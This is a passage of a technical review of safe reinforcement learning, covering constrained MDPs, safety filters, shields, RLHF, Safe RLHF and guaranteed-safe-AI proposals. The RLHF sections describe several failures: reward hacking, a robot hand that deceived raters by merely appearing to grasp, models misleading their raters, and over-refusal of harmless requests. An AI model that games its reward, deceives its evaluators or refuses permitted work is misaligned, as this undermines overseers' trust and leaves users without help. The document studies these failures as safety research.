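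A yes-or-no entry for training also doesn't show how much an agent violates its limit. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) uses two measures of this. Soft violation adds up the gap between cost and budget over all episodes, so cautious episodes cancel out dangerous ones. Hard violation adds up only the excesses. The Lagrangian agent that settled into the sequence A, B, B had gaps of +2, −1 and −1, which sum to zero. Its soft violation therefore stops growing, while its hard violation rises by 2 every three rounds until training ends. Even a low hard violation limits only the total excess, so individual episodes can still be unsafe.

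### Where the constraint comes from

Both surveys assume that someone has already supplied the constraint. Zhao and colleagues distinguish known cost functions from learned ones, but even a learned cost is the agent's estimate of something the environment or a data set supplies. They mention that people could provide the safety critic but don't discuss who those people would be or how they would decide.

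AutoCost reports that standard algorithms keep violating constraints even with a limit of zero, and it uses an automated evolutionary search to find a cost function that trains agents better. The search can find a more effective way to teach an existing constraint, but somebody still has to define the violations that determine whether it succeeded.

The conversions all preserve the original cost function, so none of them can show that it leaves out the vase. Neither survey records who chose the limit a method uses, although the people who walk through the corridor may want a lower limit than the company that bought the robot. Wachi and colleagues see promise in constraints written in ordinary language, which would let more people state what they want, but they leave these constraints outside their theory.

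The two surveys also leave out most methods that have no explicit constraint. Wachi and colleagues cover only one of the four kinds of optimization criterion in the 2015 taxonomy, and Zhao and colleagues refer readers elsewhere for risk-sensitive learning. An agent that maximizes its worst possible return has no cost function or limit to list in either survey's table. The same is true of a robot that copies a careful teacher, or one whose teacher takes over the controls when it heads for the vase.

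## Surveys that sort methods by what enforces safety, 2023 to 2026

Zhao's survey grouped methods mainly by timing and separated safety layers from end-to-end policies only within that grouping. Other surveys classify all methods by the component that enforces safety. They cover much of what Brunke and colleagues called certifying learned control, in which a separate component corrects a policy that may not account for safety.

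### Checking an action before it happens

At each step, a safety filter checks whether the robot could still stay safe after taking the policy's proposed action. If not, the filter substitutes an acceptable action, often the one closest to the proposal.

The check has to look further ahead than the next step. Suppose the office robot can reduce its speed by at most 1 meter per second every second. At 2 meters per second, it needs 2 meters to stop. If it is 1 meter from a glass cabinet at that speed, it hasn't hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent a collision. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) therefore distinguishes two kinds of sets. The constraint set contains every state that is not itself a failure. A safe set contains only non-failure states, and some policy can keep the robot inside it forever.

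They show that an ideal filter needs no information about the task. It overrides only actions that would immediately take the robot out of the largest possible safe set, so the policy can still reach the best performance that safety allows. Engineers could build such a filter once and use it for any task, such as carrying glasses or delivering mail. For most robots of practical interest, nobody can compute the largest safe set, so real filters use smaller ones and block some harmless actions.

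### Barrier functions and RL-CBF

A control barrier function $h(x)$ describes a safe set with a number that is positive inside the set, zero at its edge and negative outside. The filter limits how fast $h$ may fall, and the limit tightens near the edge. For a system whose state changes at the rate $f(x)+g(x)u$ under action $u$, the filter solves

$$\min_{u}\;\tfrac12\lVert u-u_{\pi}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)+\alpha\,h(x)\ge 0,$$

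where $u_\pi$ is the policy's proposal and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The term with $\nabla h$ is the rate at which $h$ would change. Because the constraint is linear in $u$, this is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve at every step.

Suppose a robot can change its speed almost instantly. Its distance from the cabinet is $h$ meters and its speed towards the cabinet is $u$ meters per second, so $h$ falls at the rate $u$. With $\alpha=1$ per second, the constraint becomes $u\le h$. If the policy outputs a speed of 1.5 meters per second, the filter leaves it unchanged at a distance of 2 meters but cuts it to 0.5 meters per second at a distance of 0.5 meters. The robot slows down as it approaches and never touches the glass.

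RL-CBF (Cheng and colleagues, 2019) trains an agent behind a filter of this kind. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain that it also trains a neural network to predict the filter's correction, and adds the prediction to the agent's proposed action before the check. The adjusted action is often already safe, in which case the filter doesn't need to solve the program. A bad prediction can't cause a violation, because the filter still checks the adjusted action. RL-CBF learned faster than ordinary reinforcement learning on a pendulum task and a car-following task.

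Krasowski and colleagues include RL-CBF among methods with hard guarantees during both training and operation, which agrees with Wachi's survey but not Zhao's. They add that some listed methods would need a bound on disturbances for the guarantee to hold.

### Shields built from logical rules

Some safety rules concern the order of events. For example, a robot that has driven through the loading bay must not enter the kitchen until someone has cleaned its wheels, so its position alone doesn't show whether it may go in. Engineers can write such rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what is always true, what happens next, or what stays true until something else happens. A shield is a safety filter built from a rule of this kind.

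Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out the usual construction, which works for rules whose every violation shows up after a finite number of steps:

1. Label each state with the facts that the rule mentions, such as "kitchen" or "wheels cleaned".
2. Translate the rule into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the labels and remembers what matters. The wheel rule needs three memory states: clean, dirty and violated.
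3. Pair each state of the environment with each memory state, so that "corridor, dirty" and "corridor, clean" become different situations.
4. Find the situations from which the agent can't avoid a violation, and block actions that could lead to them.

If the only way out of the loading bay leads through the kitchen, the shield has to stop the robot from entering the loading bay.

In the shield that Alshiekh and colleagues introduced in 2018, the agent ranks several actions and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. If none of these is safe, it picks another action that is safe at random. According to Krasowski and colleagues, the work of building the automaton grows exponentially with the number of states, so the method suits only small, discrete problems. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is a survey devoted to shields.

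### Replacement, projection and masking

Krasowski and colleagues found 620 papers on safe learning and kept the 47 they judged to offer hard safety guarantees. They classify these by what happens to the agent's action. Suppose a robot can move at any speed from −2 to 2 meters per second, where negative speeds are backwards, but the filter can prove safety only for speeds from −1 to 1, and the policy proposes 1.5.

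| Category | What happens to an unsafe action | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | The filter substitutes a backup controller's action or a random safe one | 0, if the backup stops the robot |
| Projection | The filter substitutes the nearest safe action | 1 |
| Masking | The agent can choose only among safe actions | 0.75 |

With a finite list of actions, masking removes the unsafe ones and scales up the probabilities of the rest:

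$$\pi_m(a\mid s)=\frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'\text{ safe}}\pi(a'\mid s)},$$

where $\varphi(s,a)$ is 1 for a verified action and 0 otherwise. If the policy gives "fast" a probability of 0.5, "slow" 0.3 and "stop" 0.2, and "fast" is unsafe, the others rise to 0.6 and 0.4. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues propose squeezing the full range into the safe range, which turns 1.5 into 0.75. This also changes proposals that were already safe: a speed of 0.8 becomes 0.4.

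They compared the three categories on simulations of a pendulum and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. Every filter used the same safe set, so the comparison isolates how each filter changes the action. They tested five versions of standard learning algorithms with ten training runs each. No filtered agent violated the constraints. The table gives the average reward for three of the algorithms on the quadrotor after training. Values closer to zero are better.

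| Algorithm | No filter | Replacement with a random safe action | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.86 | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| TD3 | −0.90 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 |

Replacement did best on average over the five algorithms, and Krasowski and colleagues note that it was also the easiest to implement for continuous actions. But projection did better with continuous PPO, and masking did better with TD3, an algorithm that learns from stored experience. Without a filter, these two algorithms had violation rates of about 0.95. Discrete PPO without a filter had no violations in the final tests and the highest reward in its row, so the filter's advantage there was in preventing violations during training. Krasowski and colleagues say that two stabilization tasks are too few to settle which approach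 is best.

They object to projection partly for practical reasons. It moves unsafe proposed actions to the edge of the safe set, where the agent may have few safe actions left for the next step. Small numerical errors can then leave the optimization problem with no solution. They would use projection mainly where designers already have a barrier function or a predictive controller.

### Learning behind a filter

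If the policy proposes a speed of 1.5 and the robot moves at 1, the learning algorithm has to attribute the reward to one speed or the other. Krasowski and colleagues tried four arrangements, in which the agent learned from its own proposal, from its proposal with a penalty whenever the filter changed it, from the executed action, or from both the penalized proposal and the executed action. The penalty gave the best results on average.

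PPO, which assumes that its data come from its own current policy, did worse when it learned from the executed action. With discrete PPO and random replacement, the filter changed 2 percent of actions when the agent learned from its proposals and 82 percent when it learned from the replacements, and the average reward fell from −0.13 to −0.42. Both versions belong to the same category and neither violated a constraint, despite the difference in how often the filter intervened. With TD3, which can use data from other policies, learning from the executed action reduced interventions from 12 to 7 percent.

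Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested this dependence in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* by training 880 agents with several kinds of filter or none, then evaluating them with the filter on and off. They conclude that training behind a filter always risks making the agent depend on it. For example, a robot may never learn to brake if a filter has always stopped it in front of the cabinet. This matters less if the filter stays on after training, but safety then depends entirely on the filter's assumptions being true.

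The filters that helped learning most in their study switch to a backup controller at the edge of a predefined safe set. This is a form of replacement, so two separate experiments support replacement over small corrections. Hamilton and colleagues also reran other researchers' code after removing unequal conditions, such as easier starting positions for the safe agents. Almost all the claimed improvements disappeared, which is a reason to distrust many published comparisons.

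### One structure for reachability, barriers and prediction

Krasowski and colleagues classify filters by their output. Hsu and colleagues identify three parts that every filter has: a monitor that checks the proposed action, an intervention that changes it, and a fallback strategy that could keep the robot safe from then on. They sort filters by how these parts work, how designers obtain the fallback, and what guarantee the filter provides.

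| Filter | How it checks | How it intervenes | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | Looks up a precomputed safety value for the next state | Switches to the safest policy | Feasible for at most about six continuous state variables |
| Control barrier function | Tests how fast $h$ would fall | Chooses the nearest acceptable action | Someone has to find a valid $h$ |
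| Model predictive shielding | Simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback | Switches to the fallback | A weak fallback causes many interventions |
| Tube-based predictive filter | Searches for a plan that stays safe despite disturbances | Takes the first action of the plan closest to the proposal | Heavy computation at every step |

Reachability analysis treats safety as a game against the worst possible disturbances. Let $g(x)$ be the distance to the nearest failure, $d$ a disturbance and $f(x,u,d)$ the next state. Starting from a final step where $V$ equals $g$, the computation works backwards:

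$$V_k(x)=\min\Big\{g(x),\;\max_{u}\min_{d}V_{k+1}\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\Big\}.$$

The result is the smallest margin that the agent will have if it acts as safely as possible. Without disturbances, a robot 3 meters from the cabinet at 2 meters per second can brake and stop with 1 meter to spare, so $V=1$. From 1 meter away at the same speed, it can't stop in time, so $V$ is negative. The largest safe set contains exactly the states where $V$ is at least zero.

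Model predictive shielding simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback, rather than computing this set. It accepts the proposal only if the fallback would bring the robot safely to a known safe state, such as a standstill. If a later proposal fails the check, the robot follows the fallback that the filter verified one step earlier. The robot therefore always has a safe fallback, provided that it had one at the start and the model is accurate.

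These methods are closely related. Where $V$ is smooth, it is a valid barrier function. A predictive shield with the largest safe set and the best safety policy makes the same decisions as the reachability filter. The methods therefore differ mainly in what they approximate and how many harmless actions they block as a result. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three filters that use backup controllers on the second difference, based on the states in which each leaves the policy's actions unchanged.

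Sorting methods by the component that enforces safety shows what people have to trust. Hsu and colleagues use this to answer the objection that guarantees promise an impossible absolute safety. They reply that a guarantee means only that a system will avoid certain failures under certain conditions, such as a limited range of weather or traffic. Some of these conditions are quite lenient. For example, Krasowski and colleagues report that designers often don't count unavoidable violations caused by others.

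This way of sorting can also group together methods that offer very different levels of protection. A neural network that predicts failure and a reachability value both give the filter a score to check, so Hsu and colleagues describe both as value-based monitors. They warn that filters using neural critics have no guarantees, so their classification needs a separate entry for assurance.

### Lyapunov and barrier functions in learning

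Kushwaha and Biron use a narrower classification, which covers only methods based on barrier functions, Lyapunov functions (which establish stability) or both. Within these three groups, they list seven roles the function can have in the algorithm, including reward shaping, regularization of the training loss, action filtering and formal verification.

A list of methods that "use barrier functions" would not show how each method uses its function, which can matter more than the function itself. If designers add a barrier function to the reward, the agent has an incentive to stay in the safe set but can still leave it. If they put the same function in a filter, the filter can block each action that would break the barrier condition.

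Kushwaha and Biron name infeasibility and deadlock as the open problems for barrier filters. Infeasibility means that no available action satisfies the constraint. In the earlier example, the filter requires a speed of at most 0.5 meters per second at half a meter from the cabinet. A robot that arrives there at 2 meters per second can't brake instantly, so no action satisfies the constraint. This happens because the designers chose an $h$ that ignores braking distance.

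In a deadlock, the filter keeps the robot safe, but the robot stops making progress on its task. If someone stands in the kitchen doorway and the policy keeps proposing to drive straight ahead, the nearest safe action at each step is to stop. The robot could go around by another door, but a filter that corrects one action at a time doesn't search for other routes. Combining the Lyapunov and barrier functions can turn the deadlock into infeasibility, because the Lyapunov condition requires progress towards the kitchen while the barrier condition forbids it. Some combined filters include a slack variable that relaxes one of the conditions. If the Lyapunov condition is relaxed, the robot stays safe but may still be stuck at the door.

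Kushwaha and Biron grade seven earlier surveys on eight topics in a table. One topic is the literature of 2023 to 2025, which none of the seven could have covered because they date from 2015 to 2022. Kushwaha and Biron also claim that every prior review stops at 2022 or earlier.

This is true of the seven surveys in the table but not of the field. The table omits Krasowski and colleagues' survey, which includes papers from 2023, among them a projection method that its developers tested on a small physical race car. It also omits the 2023 surveys by Hsu and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues, and Wachi's 2024 survey. A narrower version of the claim is more convincing, because none of these four surveys is devoted to Lyapunov and barrier functions in reinforcement learning. Krasowski and colleagues, for example, discuss barrier functions mainly as one way to set up projection.

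### Shields with uncertain models

Most shields require the probability that each action will lead to each next state, at least where safety is concerned. Designers can estimate these probabilities from data, but an estimate may be too low. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead learn, for each probability, a range that contains the true value with high confidence, and require the rule to hold under the worst values in these ranges.

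Their shield gives the agent a violation budget $y$, the probability of breaking the rule that it may still use up. In each state, the shield allows a random choice among actions only if

$$\mathbb{E}_{a}\Big[\sup_{P}\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\big[v(s')\big]\Big]\le y,$$

where $P$ ranges over the plausible transition probabilities and $v(s')$ is the budget that the agent will have in the next state. A state where the rule is already broken uses a budget of 1. Every other state needs at least enough to cover the danger the agent can't avoid from there.

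Suppose the robot may break its rule with probability at most 0.05 over the whole run. A shortcut has an estimated 0.03 probability of causing a violation, but the data are consistent with anything from 0.01 to 0.06, and the robot can avoid all further risk afterwards. A shield that relies on the estimate always allows the shortcut, which exceeds the limit if the true probability is 0.06. The robust shield lets the robot take the shortcut with probability at most $\tfrac56$, since $\tfrac56\times0.06=0.05$. If more data narrow the range to 0.02–0.04, the robot may always take it.

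Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, their shield allows exactly the policies that are safe under all the plausible probabilities. In their experiments, shields built from single estimates could violate the safety requirement, while the robust shields met it and allowed higher returns as the data grew.

"Shield" has a weaker meaning here than in Krasowski and colleagues' survey, which admits only hard guarantees. The new guarantee limits the chance of any violation during a run, and it holds only with the confidence that the data support. It applies throughout training, but the data have to come from a simulator or from earlier runs on the real system, and the shield can't protect anyone during those earlier runs.

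## Alignment surveys and the training of language models, 2021 to 2026

Every shield and safety filter needs a rule or a set of unsafe states written in advance. People can write such a rule for a robot that carries glasses, but for a chatbot they would have to define which of countless possible answers are harmful. Developers train the language models behind chatbots partly by reinforcement learning, and they usually use people's judgments to determine what counts as a good answer. Most surveys of safe reinforcement learning take these requirements as given, while surveys of alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values, treat finding them as part of the problem.

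### Where alignment surveys put safe reinforcement learning

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) names four problems. Robustness means withstanding rare events and deliberate attacks. Monitoring means detecting hazards, including misuse and hidden faults in a model. Alignment means building models that represent and safely pursue hard-to-specify human values. Systemic safety means using machine learning against wider risks, such as cyberattacks. These headings describe what researchers can do about a hazard, whereas Amodei and colleagues had sorted accidents by where the fault arises.

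Safe exploration, one of the five problems of 2016, has no heading in Hendrycks and colleagues' paper, although some of its methods reappear. Under monitoring, for example, detecting an unfamiliar situation can trigger a fail-safe policy and alert a person. García and Fernández's PI-SRL also hands over control in unfamiliar states, but to protect an agent that is still learning, while Hendrycks and colleagues are mainly concerned with systems in use. They chose problems that they expect to become harder as models become more capable, and the mistakes an agent makes early in learning aren't an obvious example.

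*AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) gives the field four aims: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality (RICE). It divides the work into forward alignment, which trains a system to meet a set of requirements, and backward alignment, which checks the result and governs its use. The last column of the table gives the nearest counterpart in the safe reinforcement learning surveys.

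| Half | Area | Question | Nearest counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Learning from feedback | How should people's judgments shape the system's behavior? | Teacher advice |
| Forward | Learning under distribution shift | Will the system still behave well when its inputs change? | Robust methods and changing environments |
| Backward | Assurance | What evidence shows that the system is aligned? | Certificates and verification |
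| Backward | Governance | What rules should developers and governments apply? | None |

The two halves form a cycle in which testers evaluate the trained system, revise the requirements based on what they find, and pass them to the next round of training. The requirements can therefore change between rounds, whereas a CMDP's cost function and budget stay fixed. If a tester sees the cleaning robot break a vase, testers can add a requirement about vases to the next version. Ji and colleagues want evaluation before, during and after training, so a check on what an agent does while it learns would belong to assurance.

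Alignment surveys from this period trace most failures to either reward hacking, in which the agent exploits flaws in its reward, or goal misgeneralization, in which it learns a different goal that happened to fit its training. Goal misgeneralization can happen even with a perfect reward. In the video game CoinRun, for instance, an agent learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin was during training, and kept doing so when experimenters moved the coin.

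The causes can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a chatbot gives a detailed but harmful answer. If the people who rated its training answers gave such detail high marks, the chatbot is doing what the reward taught it, but if they gave it low marks, the chatbot has misgeneralized. The answer alone doesn't show which happened, just as a broken vase alone didn't show whether the robot had a specification problem or a robustness problem.

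Later papers have kept the distinction between forward and backward alignment but defined it differently. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) defines backward alignment as changing a trained model during or after deployment, which excludes the pre-deployment evaluations that Ji and colleagues include. It also distinguishes methods that learn from observed preferences from methods that follow explicit principles. A shield on a deployed system would fall under the second category. *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes turning backward alignment from passive evaluation into an engineering practice, with safety objectives that developers can inspect and reuse separately from the policy.

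### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The usual way to train a language model on people's judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the terms of a Markov decision process, the prompt is the state, the answer is the action and the language model is the policy. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe three steps, which usually start from a model that developers have already trained on a large amount of text:

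1. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and people evaluate them, often by choosing the better of two.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

Developers repeat the steps as the model changes. In the second step, most methods assume that the probability of a person preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for prompt $x$ depends on the difference between their scores:

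$$\Pr(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(R(y_1,x)-R(y_2,x)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two answers score 2 and 1, a person is expected to choose the first about 73 percent of the time. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction. Comparisons therefore show which answer is better but not whether either is good enough, so they can't set a constraint's limit on their own.

The third step maximizes the expected score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model:

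$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(y,x)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original model, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two models' probabilities differ and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. CPO also limits how far a policy can move, but from one update to the next, whereas this penalty ties the policy to a fixed starting point.

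Casper and colleagues sort the failures of RLHF by whether they arise in the feedback, the reward model or the policy. They add a fourth set of problems that come from training the reward model and the policy together. Developers can use these categories to decide where to look for a fix. For example, better raters won't help an agent like the one in CoinRun, which learned the wrong goal even though its reward was correct.

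Human feedback can fail because the raters have harmful opinions, make mistakes or can't see enough. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues cite, people trained a robot hand to grasp an object by judging flat images of it. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked like a grasp. Raters can also miss faults that are visible to them. In another experiment, people who had unlimited time to check summaries of passages missed more than half of the critical errors.

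A reward model can fail even when each rater is careful. Ji and colleagues note that one reward model may not adequately represent the values of a diverse society, and *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that disagreement among raters limits how accurate any reward model can be. The same survey notes that maximizing the expected score tends to concentrate the language model on a few high-scoring kinds of answer. Too much safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

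Casper and colleagues also classify problems by whether they can be solved within RLHF. They call raters' careless mistakes tractable, because more time or better checking would reduce them. They call a model's ability to mislead its raters fundamental, because the model is trained on their approval rather than on whether its answers are good. Fully solving a fundamental problem would require a method other than RLHF. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is not sharp, but it separates problems that justify more spending on feedback from those that need an additional safeguard.

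### Safe RLHF

Ordinary RLHF combines everything people care about in one score. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) separated helpfulness from harmlessness and treated harmlessness as a constraint. They describe the method as the first to integrate safe reinforcement learning with RLHF. Several of them also worked on Ji's survey.

Crowdworkers first labeled each answer as safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and as unsafe otherwise. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer may rank higher for helpfulness and a refusal higher for harmlessness.

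The helpfulness rankings train a reward model as before. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels train a cost model $C(y,x)$, which gives harmful answers positive scores and harmless ones negative scores. For a pair in which $y_1$ is the more harmful answer, training minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_1,x)-C(y_2,x)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_1C(y_1,x)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_2C(y_2,x)\big),$$

where $s$ is $+1$ for an answer labeled harmful and $-1$ for one labeled harmless. The first term teaches the model which answer is worse, and the other two fix the zero that comparisons can't provide. When Dai and colleagues used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, harmlessness improved much less, so the rankings appear to add useful information.

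They wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero. This is a state-wise constraint, and they found it hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they replaced it with a limit on the average:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(y,x)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\big[C(y,x)\big]+d\le 0.$$

Here a larger $d$ makes the constraint stricter, whereas a larger budget in a CMDP loosens it. The algorithm enforces the constraint with the Lagrangian method, adjusting the penalty on harm during training.

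A limit on this average is weaker than one in the usual CMDP, because costs can be negative. If nine answers have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 5, the average is −0.4. With $d=0$, the model satisfies its constraint even though one answer in ten is harmful. Setting $d$ to 0.5 would rule this out, but the model could pass again if its nine harmless answers each had a cost of −2. Wachi and colleagues showed that a limit on expected violations also limits the chance of any violation, but their result doesn't apply here because it requires costs that can't cancel one another.

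### The results from 2023

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that could follow simple instructions, in three rounds. From the second round on, they also searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the training set. On the team's own test prompts, human evaluators judged 53.08 percent of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, compared with 2.45 percent of the final model's.

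Human judges also compared the models directly. Dai and colleagues converted the results into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players by their wins and losses. The final model scored about 364 points higher than Alpaca for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, it would win about 89 percent of comparisons with Alpaca on helpfulness and 80 percent on harmlessness.

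They also tested fixed penalties, using $R-\nu C$ with seven weights $\nu$ from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one quality at the expense of the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable multiplier, with GPT-4 as the judge. The result is good evidence for Ray and colleagues' argument that designers can't easily choose a penalty in advance, though it comes from one small model and an automated judge.

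These numbers are now dated. Dai and colleagues noted at the time that newer base models had appeared, and their training covered only single questions and answers, not longer conversations. The lasting result is that a constrained objective can work for a language model. The final model still gave a harmful answer to about one test prompt in 40, and Dai and colleagues recommended further checks before and after the model answers.

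### What a satisfied constraint shows

In Safety Gym, the environment computes the cost by counting exactly what the researchers chose to count, so an agent that stays within its budget has met the stated requirement. In Safe RLHF, the constraint applies to a cost model's prediction of how crowdworkers would judge an answer. The cost model from the third and last round of training correctly classified 85.88 percent of test answers as safe or unsafe. Because the cost model makes errors, training a language model against it rewards answers whose harm it underestimates.

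The labels were also uncertain. Crowdworkers agreed on safety 66.53 percent of the time. Judging helpfulness and safety separately did help, since agreement was 61.65 percent when they gave a single overall preference. But when people disagree about whether an answer is harmful, no cost model can match all of them, and a satisfied constraint may reflect the opinion of whichever raters the company hired.

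A hand-written cost can also be wrong, but anyone can read a rule that counts broken glasses and notice that it omits vases. An omission is much harder to spot in a neural network's scores, so developers need separate evidence about the cost model, such as tests on new kinds of prompts and judgments from people who did not label its data.

Learning the cost from raters can also capture requirements that no designer had thought of, an advantage that the safe reinforcement learning surveys mostly leave out. For example, a rater might see a vase break and mark it as harmful. Ray and colleagues suggested learning costs from people in 2019, and Safe RLHF does this for text. The method still depends on the rater noticing the harm, and the robot hand example shows that raters may not.

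### Successors from 2025 and 2026

Most of the later methods keep the separate reward and cost models and change how they enforce the constraint. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the approach to multimodal models, which handle other kinds of data, such as images, as well as text. It updates the multiplier on a logarithmic scale:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C,$$

where $J_C$ is a moving average of the recent excess cost. This keeps $\lambda$ above zero, but it also makes a small multiplier slow to recover. With $\alpha=0.1$ and an excess of 0.5, one update raises a multiplier of 1 by about 5 percent and a multiplier of 0.1 by only 0.5 percent. If a long safe period has brought the penalty down, the model can give many harmful answers before the penalty catches up.

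*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) introduces HC-RLHF, a method intended to provide a safety guarantee instead of relying on a penalty that eventually settles. It searches for a helpful model in two steps and aims to return one that meets the safety constraint with high probability. In tests on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, it produced safe models with high probability and could improve both harmlessness and helpfulness over earlier methods. The guarantee accounts for the limited data used to estimate safety. However, the safety scores come from a learned cost model, so high confidence in a low score doesn't establish that people would find the answers safe.

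*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty, the kind of weighting that Safe RLHF had outperformed, aiming for a result that developers can certify. Two other methods, SafeDPO and RAD, appear in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026). SafeDPO solves the constrained problem by supervised learning, without a separate reinforcement learning stage. RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, so it can treat two models with the same average cost differently. This addresses the weakness of the average more directly than a larger $d$ does.

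*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* introduces LARA, which leaves the trained model unchanged and adjusts the balance between reward and cost as the model produces its answer. Like a safety filter, LARA acts after training and can work with a policy that somebody else trained. But it adjusts a trade-off, whereas the filters in Krasowski and colleagues' survey block any action they can't prove safe.

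The categories of the earlier surveys fit Safe RLHF and its successors fairly well. Safe RLHF limits an expected cost, HC-RLHF adds a confidence level to that limit, RAD constrains the distribution of costs, and LARA moves enforcement out of training. The earlier categories don't record where the safety requirement comes from, but the methods differ much less in that respect.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

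The 2024 position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes starting with a mathematical safety specification, then producing a proof or a numerical bound showing that the AI system meets it. This closely resembles the control-theory pattern in Brunke and colleagues' review, in which engineers start with a model of the system and a constraint, then certify a controller. The position paper extends the pattern from robots to AI in general.

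The approach has three parts. A world model predicts how the system's outputs affect the world, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks the system against both. The system can remain a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier can show that the network's outputs are safe.

This approach differs from Safe RLHF mainly in its use of a world model. A cost model scores the text of an answer, but harm often depends on what happens next. Advice to double a dose may help one patient and kill another. A score based only on the text may be the same in both cases, but a specification about outcomes can distinguish them if the world model includes the patient.

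The paper ranks world models from Level 0 to Level 5 and specifications from Level 0 to Level 7 by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Part | Level | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| World model | 0 | No explicit model; the training data contain the assumptions |
| World model | 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| World model | 3 | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully checked |
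| World model | 4 | Models that a formal proof connects to the laws of physics |
| Specification | 1 | Human judges' intuitions and preferences |
| Specification | 3 | Hand-written rules for limited properties |
| Specification | 4 | A logical rule that uses neural networks to recognize human concepts |
| Specification | 7 | Everything people might want, in every context |

These two scales rank the basis for the assumptions behind a constraint. Brunke and colleagues' earlier classification left this out, since its three levels rank only how firmly a constraint holds if the assumptions are true. Safe RLHF would rank near the bottom of both scales because it has no explicit model of consequences and takes its specification from human judges.

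A guarantee still depends on how accurate its world model is. The paper gives a simple case in which the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step. A policy that is provably safe in the model for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With an error rate of one in a thousand, this bound drops to about 37 percent after 1,000 steps.

The paper gives three replies to the possible objection that the world is too complicated to model well enough. A verifier can take the model's uncertainty into account, every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world that a model at least makes explicit, and an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. The last argument is weaker, because people may not be able to check a model that helps a machine plan. The paper acknowledges this difficulty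 for models of human behavior and suggests checking safety against a set of possible behaviors. Robust control treats disturbances in much the same way and has a similar drawback, which is that a wider set places more restrictions on what the system may do.

Writing the specification may be harder still. Engineers routinely specify that a drone must stay in a safe region, but the paper concedes that a ban on "harmful" advice would need a very detailed world model and that people disagree about borderline cases. Forbidding only advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful would require a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network. The return to the control-theory pattern therefore helps most where engineers already had good specifications, and the problem of specifying what a chatbot must not do remains much the same.

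### Once people accept a cost

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning can reply that they never meant their tools to choose the requirement. Kushwaha and colleagues propose combining the two kinds of work, so that an agent learns the right objective from people and respects constraints while pursuing it. This division of labor is sensible because, once people have accepted a cost function, the mathematics of enforcing it is the same whether an engineer wrote it or a network learned it.

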